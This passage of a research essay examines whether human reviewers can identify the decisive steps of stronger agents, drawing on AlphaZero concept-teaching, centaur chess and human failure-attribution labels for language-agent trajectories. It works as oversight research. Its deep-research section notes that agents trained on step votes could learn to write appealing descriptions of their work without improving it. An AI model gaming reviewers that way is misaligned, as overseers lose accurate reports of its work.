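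The famous cases can't show how common each kind is, because a move becomes famous only if people notice it, and quiet moves that everyone overlooked are missing. We know about the pawn move on move 26 only because a grandmaster asked why a number had changed. Winning also helps make a move famous, and few people would still be discussing move 37 if AlphaGo had lost that game. "Move 37" has since become a compliment. Google DeepMind (2026) writes that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had a "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices.

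It is plausible that experts overlook quiet moves more often than surprising ones, but the claim rests on a few examples and on how people notice things. No study seems to have measured the difference. Researchers could take a random sample of engine games, compute the uplift of every move, and ask grandmasters to mark the decisive ones without engine help. The share of high-uplift moves they leave unmarked would measure how much reviewers miss. The difference would also matter for training, because feedback that rewards only the steps people notice would leave out the quiet ones, as a later section discusses.

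### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

An experiment with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, provides the best evidence that experts can follow a much stronger agent without its help, despite what the cases so far might suggest. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that people don't seem to use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles.

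They represented an idea, or concept, as a direction v in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for a position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same search. If z⁺ stands for the network's numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one, then v must satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the two lines

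The method picks a direction that satisfies this and has as few nonzero entries as possible. For ideas that consist of avoiding something, it reverses the inequality. In effect, it finds what the good continuation had more of than the bad ones throughout, so it suits plans better than single tactical shots.

The researchers removed 97.6% of the directions because a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn them from examples. They then removed 27.1% of the rest as already familiar, because the patterns in human games described them at least as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's games did.

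Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
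| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, though the fourth only slightly. Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because an ordinary calculation across concepts, with eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, gives at least 0.3. The improvement would probably still be more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

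A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group. After seeing a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was wrong, a grandmaster might simply start looking for unnatural moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves habitually. They did include a control when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained some copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those copies improved much less. The same comparison with people would have shown whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts or only become more suspicious of obvious moves. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, although the researchers assigned them at random.

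One of the puzzles shows how quiet a superhuman move can be. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could drive it back with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that Black's pawn had advanced one square. Four moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. White stood better because the advanced pawn left Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. A reviewer would almost certainly mark the queen sacrifice, and might mistake the bishop's detour for a wasted move.

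The grandmasters could often appreciate such ideas once they had seen them. One clearly explained why a modest queen move was useful, including the unnatural pawn break it prepared. The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so they had found the right candidate but misjudged it. It was harder to state what all the puzzles for one concept had in common, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not capture it.

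Strong players may misread an agent's moves because the agent relies less on human concepts in the computations that matter most to its play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read familiar concepts, such as control of the center, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy from its deeper layers, which matter more for its strength. Low accuracy could also mean that the method fails to find a concept that is still there in another form, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

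The experiment with grandmasters shows that some of the skill gap can close quickly when the stronger agent provides well-chosen examples with answers. But the players didn't have to find the important positions, because the researchers had already picked them, starting with ones where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. A grandmaster given a puzzle also knows that there is something to find. Someone reviewing a whole game would have to notice that the bishop's detour mattered without being told.

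## Centaur play and the choice of when to trust the engine

A centaur is a human and an engine playing as one side, with the human choosing the move. Unlike the grandmasters with their puzzles, centaur players get no hint that a position matters, and they decide every turn whether to follow the engine or overrule it. Overruling a much stronger engine helps only in positions where the human's judgment is better, and a good centaur player has to recognize those positions during the game.

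### The freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov proposed centaur chess after his loss to Deep Blue. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played the first match, each using an engine, and drew 3–3. From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments were open to any combination of players and computers.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first Freestyle tournament with three ordinary computers. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1381, which is club level. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had help. Two Hydra machines, built specially for chess and running on 16 and 32 processors, had already been eliminated (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005).

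The amateurs' own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), suggests that their success owed more to method and preparation than to knowing better than the grandmasters when to trust the machine. They took candidate moves from experience or from what their engines agreed on, usually kept three or fewer, and compared the resulting lines in two engines whose tendencies they knew well. Before the decisive game against Dobrov, Stephen had tried out the opening in hundreds of engine games. He had found his 16th move in a correspondence game months earlier, and two moves later the pair could see no good continuation for Black.

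They did overrule the engines in that game. On move 23 they moved their queen instead of playing the pawn move that nearly every engine recommended, because they thought this would force Dobrov to misplace his own. They played the pawn move one turn later anyway and went on to win, but the win doesn't show that the queen move was better. In another match they ran into positions too complicated to resolve in the time they had, and in one game they probably had a losing position. Most of their advantage seems to have come from preparation and from using the engines well, so their victory is weak evidence that they could spot decisive moves.

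It is also unclear how much better centaurs were than engines alone. *Modeling the Centaur* reports that a centaur consistently took first place. But in 2007 a 32-processor computer playing on its own finished first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

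University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of moves instead of results. It uses Stockfish 4 to evaluate 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. If the two groups were equally good, each should have about 50 of the 100 best performances. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but slightly fewer than half of the 100 with the smallest average error. The groups differed in hardware and thinking time, so neither figure isolates the human contribution, which may well have been real but wasn't large.

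### Does chess strength help?

If centaur players win by seeing what the engine misses, stronger chess players should make better centaurs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this with 112 players who had competed both with and without engines, in 3,281 tournaments up to 2017.

In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation in this sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's own rating had no detectable effect on winning and a negligible effect on losing. The engine's rating made no detectable difference either, probably because everyone could get a good engine cheaply. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games, and 77% of games in tournaments where the engines played alone and people only selected and tuned them.

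Some people were still better at centaur chess than others. Krakowski and colleagues rated each player separately on earlier centaur results, and a one-standard-deviation increase in this rating raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. The rating was unrelated to ordinary chess strength. Using past results to predict later ones is a little circular, so they also counted how many different engines each player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

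The average rating in centaur events fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014, so strong players might have lost interest in centaur chess, leaving only an unusual few in the data. But the findings also held for 2005 to 2008 alone, when the field was still strong.

Nobody has established what skill in centaur play consists of. The obvious candidates are choosing an engine, adjusting its settings and building an opening database, none of which requires a player to find the decisive moment in a game. Cramton and Stephen did at least some of these things.

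The result doesn't show that chess knowledge is useless for finding such moments, though. The players' ratings averaged just over 1800 and their engines' 3155. With a gap that large, another 200 points of human strength may not matter. All the players also knew a fair amount of chess, so we can't tell from the study how someone with no knowledge of the game would do.

### What a human partner adds now

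Correspondence chess gives centaurs their best conditions. Players have days for a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation's 33rd world championship final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all ten wins occurred because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, and all were draws, according to Tani (2026) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

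With 15 players, that final has 105 games, so about 57 had finished. Together the two finals produced roughly 183 draws and no wins at the board. That run is still compatible with one decisive game in 60, and the unfinished games may be those where a player still has winning chances. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

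In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes the change from a player's perspective. He won the 32nd world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Decades earlier, Hans Berliner had finished the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

Edwards gives an example of what a human could still add before engines adopted neural networks. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have led to an ending where he had an extra pawn. But his opponent could then have blocked the position completely, making the pawn worthless. Edwards moved a rook instead and won a different ending. He had identified a step that mattered, which the engines misjudged because its consequences lay further ahead than they could search. He chose the example himself, and there is no count of how often his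 ideas were worse than the engine's.

Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the world final shows how little room humans had left by 2020 to add to the engine's play. Edwards had a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns forward until Black's position collapsed. The second step alone took dozens of moves. He believed he could force the third, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a player to claim a draw. He tried something else and the game was drawn. He thinks long maneuvers like this may be the main hope humans have left.

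The draws show that whatever the human partner adds almost never changes the result. Human partners may still contribute something, since both sides have one and a slightly better partner may get a slightly better position that still isn't enough to win. A tournament that began in November 2025 uses a finer scale, on which a draw counts 3–1 instead of 2–2 if one side is ahead in material at the end. This might reveal differences between centaurs, but not whether the human or the engine was responsible for them.

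A direct test would match centaurs against the same engines without a human. The closest is a 2017 freestyle tournament, in which an engine playing alone finished first and the best centaur finished third. A single tournament is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the other findings.

### A manager for two players

Tournament results depend on preparation, hardware and luck as well as the human's judgment. In *Modeling the Centaur*, David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein isolated the judgment by using software for every member of the team.

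One team member was a 1900-rated version of Maia, the engine that imitates human players. The other was Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself. Both moved without looking ahead. When they agreed on a move, the team played it. Otherwise, a third program, the manager, picked one of their two moves. The opponent was a weakened Stockfish.

In the first experiment the researchers used a weak version of Leela, about as good as Maia. They compared three kinds of manager:

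- The expert was a stronger version of Stockfish. It evaluated both moves and picked the one it preferred.
- The trained manager was a neural network that started with no knowledge of chess. It saw the position but not the two moves, and learned from results which player to trust.
- The oracle could simulate the opponent. It played out the game after each of the two moves and picked the move that led to the better result.

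Each team played 1,000 games. Maia alone was the better of the two players, so the possible gain is the distance from Maia's score to the oracle's:

share of possible gain = (team score − 0.3995) / (0.799 − 0.3995)

| Who chose the move | Score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0% |
| Expert, shallowest search | 0.4775 | 20% |
| Expert, best result with deeper search | 0.501 | 25% |
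| Trained manager | 0.5435 | 36% |
| Oracle | 0.799 | 100% |

All the managers made the team better than either member, but the expert gained very little from searching deeper. At its greatest depth, it would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent playing its own moves. No version of it scored above 0.501 when it had to choose between the moves of two weaker players.

A score over 1,000 games has a standard error of up to 0.016, so the rise from 0.4775 to 0.501 could be chance. The trained manager's lead over the best expert is also less certain than it looks. The differences between Maia alone and the managed teams, and between those teams and the oracle, are much too big to be chance.

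### Why more expertise added so little

The expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela would be making the moves. This is the continuation policy problem again, and an invented example shows how it leads to bad choices.

| | If the expert plays on | If the team plays on |
|---|---|---|
| Maia's move | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Leela's move | 0.60 | 0.55 |

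The expert picks Maia's move, which leaves the team 0.10 worse off. Searching deeper improves the expert's estimates of 0.70 and 0.60, but those are the wrong values to estimate. The expert overestimates what its teammates will be able to do later, an error Shoresh and Loewenstein call the curse of knowledge.

The trained manager learned from the relevant data, which was how games turned out when this particular team played on. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers played out both moves, with the current manager running the team for the rest of the game. They used the results to train the next manager and then repeated the process.

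This explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier contest in which Leela lost to a weaker engine that allowed for its partner's mistakes. But the two managers differed in more than their assumptions about later play, because only the expert saw the proposed moves. A cleaner test would have the expert evaluate the same two moves by how well this team usually does after each one.

Even in this small setting, there was no simple rule for when to trust which player. The trained manager tended to choose Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer pieces left, which may mean that Maia was better at finishing off won positions, but no single feature made much difference. The researchers trained a second network to copy the manager's choices from 15 familiar features, such as material and the freedom of the king. With this network choosing, the team scored 0.47. A simple weighted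 sum of the features chose the same player every time.

The network did learn some chess. It gave more weight to pieces under attack, although it wasn't given the rules for how pieces move. It gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves, so it probably wasn't predicting and evaluating their moves. Such measurements are only a rough guide to how a network decides, but they suggest that a manager needs some knowledge of the game and doesn't need to know more than the players.

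### Advice for players who will err later

The same problem arises when an engine advises a person. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, asked which move a helper should make for a player who will then have to continue alone. They measured the benefit of replacing the player's move with move a in position s as

benefit = Q(s, a) − V(s)

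Q(s, a) is the average result if the helper plays a and the person plays every later move. V(s) is the average result if the person plays this move too. The benefit of the helper's move is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the uplift when the same person is both the ordinary player and the continuation policy. If the helper can step in only once, the best move is the one with the highest Q, which may not be Stockfish's first choice.

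To estimate these averages, the researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games by players rated 400 to 2800. They then took 100,000 positions at each of five rating levels and simulated the rest of the game after different moves. At a rating of 800, the tailored move's win rate was more than two percentage points higher than that of Stockfish's move. At 2400, the difference was only about 0.3 points, because strong players are better at following up Stockfish's moves.

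The advantage also depended on how often the helper stepped in. Tailored moves were better for 800-rated players even when the helper made half the moves, but for 2400-rated players only when the helper made up to about one move in 20. A helper who steps in often is playing much of the game, so Stockfish's assumption of strong play afterwards is more accurate.

The simulations somewhat favor the tailored moves, because the same network chose them and played out the games. Narayanan and colleagues therefore also tested the moves with 20 club players, who played 600 games, each starting just after the recommended move. For players rated below 2000, tailored moves did significantly better than Stockfish's, by more than 35 percentage points in the weakest group. There was no difference for the strongest group.

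These gains are not typical, because the researchers picked positions where the network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. Otherwise they would have needed tens of thousands of games. The prediction was far too high for the strong players and too low for the weak ones, so the network models people less accurately than the simulations suggest. Still, the results are convincing evidence that the objectively best move can be the wrong one to recommend to ordinary players.

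Stockfish recommends moves that suit a stronger player than the one who has to continue the game. Someone reviewing a much stronger agent may instead underestimate the agent's skill, and reject a good step because they couldn't have followed it up themselves.

### When the engine is much stronger

So far the two members of the software team were about equally good, unlike a person and a modern engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three successively stronger versions of Leela, while Maia stayed at 1900. They also strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5.

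With the first of these stronger versions, both managers still improved on Leela alone, but the expert now did better than the trained manager, so knowing the team members was not always more useful than knowing chess. With the two strongest versions, neither manager improved on Leela alone. The oracle still did much better than Leela while choosing Maia's move only occasionally. The human-like player's moves were therefore still valuable in a few positions, but the other managers couldn't identify them.

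Some arithmetic shows why this gets so hard. Suppose the two players disagree 30 times in a game. In two of these cases the human-like move is better and choosing it gains 0.10. In the other 28 it is worse and choosing it costs 0.03. A manager who picks the better move 80% of the time gets

2 × 0.8 × 0.10 − 28 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.160 − 0.168 = −0.008

That is slightly worse than always trusting the engine. To break even, the manager has to be right about 81% of the time, or about 90% if the engine improves and only one of the 30 human-like moves is better. The disagreements also probably get harder to judge as the engine improves. A human partner who overrules the engine whenever it seems wrong faces the same odds, and a sensible one will eventually stop overruling it.

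The true number of valuable human moves is less certain, because the oracle had the unfair advantage of knowing exactly how the opponent would reply. After each proposed move, it played out one game with the better team member continuing, and it chose the move that led to the better result. It therefore benefited from luck, like the helper with hindsight in Keren's experiment.

Suppose that every continuation wins 40% of the time, whichever move the team chooses. The chance that at least one of two simulated games is a win is then

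1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

and the oracle gets another two tries at the next disagreement. If the programs always play the same way in the same position, it can follow a winning line to the end once it has found one. It could therefore score far above 0.40 even if no move were better than any other. The researchers point out that such a manager wouldn't be allowed in a real game.

The oracle's score of 0.799 depended partly on knowing the future, so it is not a target for a human reviewer or anyone else without that knowledge. The shares in the table measure each manager's progress toward that score, so the expert and the trained manager may have captured much more than 25% and 36% of what good judgment alone could achieve. In another respect the oracle's score is too low, because it tried only one continuation per move and a complete search could have found even better lines.

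The number of valuable moves is uncertain because the oracle's simulations continued with the stronger player, which probably biased the oracle toward that player's moves. Keren's results still agree with the general idea that a few well-timed moves account for most of the value.

No real people took part. Maia matches more than half of human moves and shares some human tendencies, such as favoring captures and checks. But a human centaur player can do things that these managers couldn't. Cramton and Stephen questioned their engines, followed the suggested lines, compared the answers, and thought of moves that no engine had proposed.

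The managers had to decide only when Maia and Leela disagreed, so they knew where to look and what the alternative was. A reviewer reading an agent's finished trajectory sees one step at a time and has to come up with the alternatives. The reviewer does know what happened next, but if a manager can't find the few valuable moves when given both options, a reviewer of similar ability probably won't find them from the record alone.

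### When people hand over control

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, observed people making a related choice in hand-and-brain chess. In this game, one partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other (the hand) chooses a move with it. Eight club players, rated from 400 to 2200, each played a game partnered with Maia and could choose their role before every move.

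The researchers analyzed 381 choices, of which 133 were switches from one role to the other. Fragility, Barthelemy's measure of tension among the pieces, averaged 0.052 before a switch and 0.044 otherwise. Moves after a switch were worse, losing about 43 centipawns on average, compared with 33 otherwise.

People probably switched because the position was difficult, and difficult positions produce worse moves anyway, so the result doesn't show that switching caused bad moves. The effects are also small, and the statistical tests treat the 381 choices as independent although only eight people made them. The study fits the evidence from thinking times, where players sensed that a position was difficult without knowing how much depended on it.

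In interviews, players said they often let Maia choose the piece when they had many options or no clear idea, but preferred to choose it themselves when they needed to protect something valuable. When Maia did something unexpected, some assumed it had seen more than they had, while others lost patience with it. Both reactions were reasonable, since this version of Maia plays at a rating of about 1500, which made it much stronger than some participants and much weaker than others, and they didn't know its rating. The study therefore provides little evidence about working with a partner who is better than every participant.

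The best evidence for that comes from outside chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers expressed differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

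| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the teams did worse than the better partner did alone. Teams outperformed both partners when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, much as in centaur chess.

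Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. They cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%.

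One can check how much the teams could have gained, as with the chess oracle. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent, the chance that at least one of them is right is

birds: 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 ≈ 0.95

reviews: 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 ≈ 0.88

A perfect manager, who always picked the right partner, would reach these scores. For birds, the people got about two thirds of the way from their own 81% to the limit of 95%. For reviews, the possible gain was even larger, from the AI's 73% to 88%, but the people scored lower than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The errors were probably not fully independent, which would lower both limits, but the contrast between the tasks is large.

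The results varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems are several years old. Most of the experiments asked people for a single choice from a fixed list, so nobody had to work out which of many steps mattered. A reviewer of a long trajectory has to find the important choice before deciding whom to trust about it, which makes the negative result for stronger AI more worrying. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence, the most popular remedies in this research, made no significant difference on average.

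## Human step labels on the work of language agents

A language agent uses a language model to choose its actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running code or answering a customer. Its trajectory is the record of those actions and their results. Since 2025, several research groups have asked people to read trajectories and mark individual steps, mostly to find out why an agent failed, a task they call failure attribution. This is the closest equivalent to chess annotation for agent work, although the annotators had help that a reviewer of a much stronger agent would lack.

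### Tracing a failure backward

In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labeled one of the largest collections of agent runs. They ran agents built on five language models on software tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, and kept 3,326 of 7,936 runs. Each executed command, such as opening a file or running the tests, counts as one step. Runs averaged between 20 and 44 steps, depending on the software that connected the model to the computer.

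The researchers did the labeling themselves. Each annotator took all the runs of a given task, which helped them get to know it well. They had the task description, a reference solution, and access to the computer environment in which the agent had worked. For a failed run, they started at the failing test and worked backward:

1. Find the step that directly produced the error in the test.
2. Ask which earlier decision led to that step.
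3. Repeat until the steps before it contain no error, or until the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.
4. Mark the earliest decision in the chain as the error-critical step, and record what kind of error it was.

In an invented example, an agent has to fix a program that prints dates in the wrong format.

- Step 6: the agent finds two files with a date function and opens the older one, which the program no longer uses.
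- Step 9: it edits that file.
- Step 14: it runs the tests, which still fail, and wrongly blames the stored data.
- Step 20: it rewrites the stored dates.
- Step 28: the final test fails because the program can't read them.

The annotator starts with the unreadable dates at step 28 and traces them to step 20, where the agent rewrote the dates because it had misread the test results at step 14. The tests were still failing at step 14 because the agent had made its step 9 edit in the wrong file, which it had chosen at step 6. Nothing before step 6 was wrong, so the annotator stops there.

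Even here, two careful annotators could disagree. Opening an unused file does no harm by itself, so one of them might mark the edit at step 9 instead. The guidelines include rules for some unclear cases. For example, a partly correct code change counts as incorrect, and a setup step that fails because of a network problem counts against the agent only if the agent could have avoided the problem.

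### Where trouble starts and where the run is lost

Backward tracing finds the step where the trouble started, while chess analysts usually want to know when the game was lost. In the game between Tartakower and Bogoljubow, Black could still have saved the game after the move that Alekhine blamed. The agent in the example could also have recovered by noticing at step 14 that its edit had changed nothing. Suppose its chance of success fell from 0.7 to 0.5 at step 6, to 0.2 at step 14 and to 0 at step 20. Backward tracing would mark step 6, but the largest drop is at step 14.

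*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the "origin" of a failure from its decisive step. The origin is the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure, and the decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided it. One annotator's origin can therefore come before another's decisive step without contradicting it, but if it comes after, the annotators disagree.

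*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known definition of a decisive step for agents. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The paper's dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which one or more agents take turns to answer a question.

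The adjustment of later steps is a very generous continuation policy. Taken literally, it repairs everything that went wrong afterwards, so any mistake counts as decisive if the task was still solvable when the agent made it. Even a harmless slip would count, so the earliest decisive error would be the earliest mistake.

The guidelines were less literal and told annotators to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, then a step by that agent. Annotators had to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. The guidelines also allowed for "some subjectivity".

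Finding out what would have happened requires restarting the agent from the corrected step. Annotators generally don't do that, so their labels are untested predictions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which adopts the Who&When approach for two sets of runs averaging 29 and 120 steps, states that annotators don't need to restart the agent.

Sometimes a run has no single decisive step. When *DoVer* (2025) rechecked labels from Who&When, it found 14 uncertain cases among the questions from one benchmark. One reason was that an agent may make several attempts in the same run, each with its own fatal error. Correcting either the first or the second attempt would have saved the run.

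### Four other ways to ask

In *Counsel* (2026), Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues gave people an easier task than searching a whole record for one step. Language models first flagged possible errors by customer-service and data-analysis agents. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then rated each flag as spot on, right about the location but wrong about the reason, or one the model should not have raised.

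*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dropped the assumption that one step is to blame. Three experts, hired after an interview and a trial task, independently marked every step they considered responsible for the failure and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a good run would look like.

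*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) collected votes from 17 students and industry researchers on agents that search the web and write long reports. The voters saw two agents' reports side by side and chose the better one. They could also vote individual steps up or down.

The quickest method is to write a single comment on the whole record, which took annotators less than five minutes in *AutoLibra* (2025) by Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues. A model then looks for the behavior the comment describes, and human checkers rated its matches fully correct in 95% of sampled cases. Because the model searches only for what the comment mentions, this method can't help with a step the annotator never noticed.

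| Source | Size | What people marked | Agreement between people | Time per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failed runs | One agent and one step | 15–30% of labels uncertain at first | About 27 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | 3,326 runs | Error-critical steps in failures, needless steps in successes | κ = 0.73 | |
| Pisupati and colleagues | 225 runs, 1,131 flags | Whether a model's flag was right | α = 0.78 | 20–30 minutes |
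| In and colleagues | 289 runs | Every step at fault | Differences in up to about 60% of cases | |
| *Deep Research Comparator* | 176 queries, 1,281 step votes | Good and bad steps | Not measured for steps | |

The 27 minutes for Who&When is the three annotators' total of 84.3 hours divided by 184 runs.

### What agreement means here

Cohen's kappa (κ) and Krippendorff's alpha (α) both measure agreement beyond what chance would produce. They are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa is

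κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each picked one of 20 steps at random, they would agree 5% of the time. With that level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.73 means that the CodeTracer annotators probably chose the same step about 74% of the time, at least in the 15% of runs that two people labeled.

People find it easier to agree on which agent was at fault than on which step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers of agent systems reached an alpha of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step before they discussed their differences. The final labels in that dataset and in Who&When are unanimous only because the annotators talked until everyone agreed.

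The experts who worked without guidance differed far more. An example from In and colleagues shows one analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first and another who considers it acceptable to start by writing code. They blame different steps because they have different ideas of a correct run. The CodeTracer annotators had much less room to differ, since they shared a reference solution, a failing test and a rule for tracing backward. They were also the paper's authors. Much of their agreement probably comes from these shared conventions, so it is only weak evidence that they found the true cause.

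Counsel has the highest agreement, but the figure comes from only 15 records. Its annotators also had the easiest job, because a flag already marked where to look.

The step votes of the deep research agents are harder to interpret. People liked GPT Researcher's reports best, but only 75% of the votes on its steps were upvotes, compared with about 90% for the other two agents. Its steps may have been worse, but the researchers suggest another explanation. GPT Researcher displays short, abstract messages in a loose order, while the lowest-ranked agent shows its thoughts and actions in detail. If so, people were partly voting on how well an agent describes its work. Training an agent on such votes could teach it to write more appealing descriptions without improving its research.

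### How well models match the labels

When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the step at fault, it was right 14.2% of the time on average with the best method, compared with about 12% for random guessing. It identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time. Accuracy on steps fell close to zero in the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

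Allowing only one correct label also makes any model look worse than it is, because when experts reasonably disagree about the step, a model that picks one expert's choice gets no credit if the label records another's. When In and colleagues sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered the experts' different views fairly well. They conclude that the poor results on Who&When came mainly from the design of the test.

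A model can also score well without analyzing the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that decisive steps cluster at certain positions in a run. In one set of failed airline bookings and changes, they came on average 84% of the way through. Always guessing the last step, or on some benchmarks the first, can therefore match many of the labels.

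Li and colleagues scored models against CodeTracer's labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of labeled steps it finds. Given only the raw records, models including GPT-5 scored 16% to 19%. When software first organized each record into a tree that separated looking around from making changes, they scored 46% to 48%. With that help, 45% of GPT-5's flags were right and it found 51% of the labeled steps. Part of the difficulty is evidently in reading a long, messy log, and that part doesn't depend on the agent outplaying the reviewer.

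In Counsel, Pisupati and colleagues report that annotators accepted the location of about 88% of the strongest model's flags and the reasoning of about 65%. Across all the models, the annotators rated 555 of 1,131 flags spot on, 289 right only about the location and 287 wrong. But they reviewed only the models' flags, so the ratings don't show how many errors the models missed.

### What the annotators had to work with

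The annotators in three studies had help judging the agents' work. The CodeTracer annotators had a reference solution, which a reviewer of a superhuman agent usually won't have, and could rerun commands to check a suspicion. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three models drafted labels after seeing the correct task specification and the details of what had failed. The annotators in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) used an evaluation of each claim in the agent's answer as a guide.

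The Who&When experiments give some idea of how much knowing the correct answer helps, though only for a model. GPT-4o read the shorter records one step at a time and found the step at fault in 26% of them when it knew the answer and in 15% when it didn't. Guessing would have found it in 19%. In the longer records, knowing the answer didn't help. None of the datasets here includes the same comparison for people, although researchers could easily run it by giving only half of the annotators the reference solution.

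Reference answers also contain mistakes. Pisupati and colleagues describe a data-analysis task in which an agent computed average prices correctly and rounded them to two decimal places. The benchmark's reference answer used unrounded numbers, so the run counted as a failure. An annotator who traced this failure backward would blame a reasonable step. To avoid such cases, the researchers dropped tasks that two leading models solved less than half the time, which also left an easier set of tasks.

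The annotators were probably also better at most of these tasks than the agents. Counsel's agents were open-weight models, one of them quite small, and its annotators were professionals in the field. When an agent failed, a person could usually recognize a better way to do the task. So these datasets measure how well people review agents at or below their own level. Their agreement figures are better treated as an upper limit on agreement about stronger agents than as an estimate of it.

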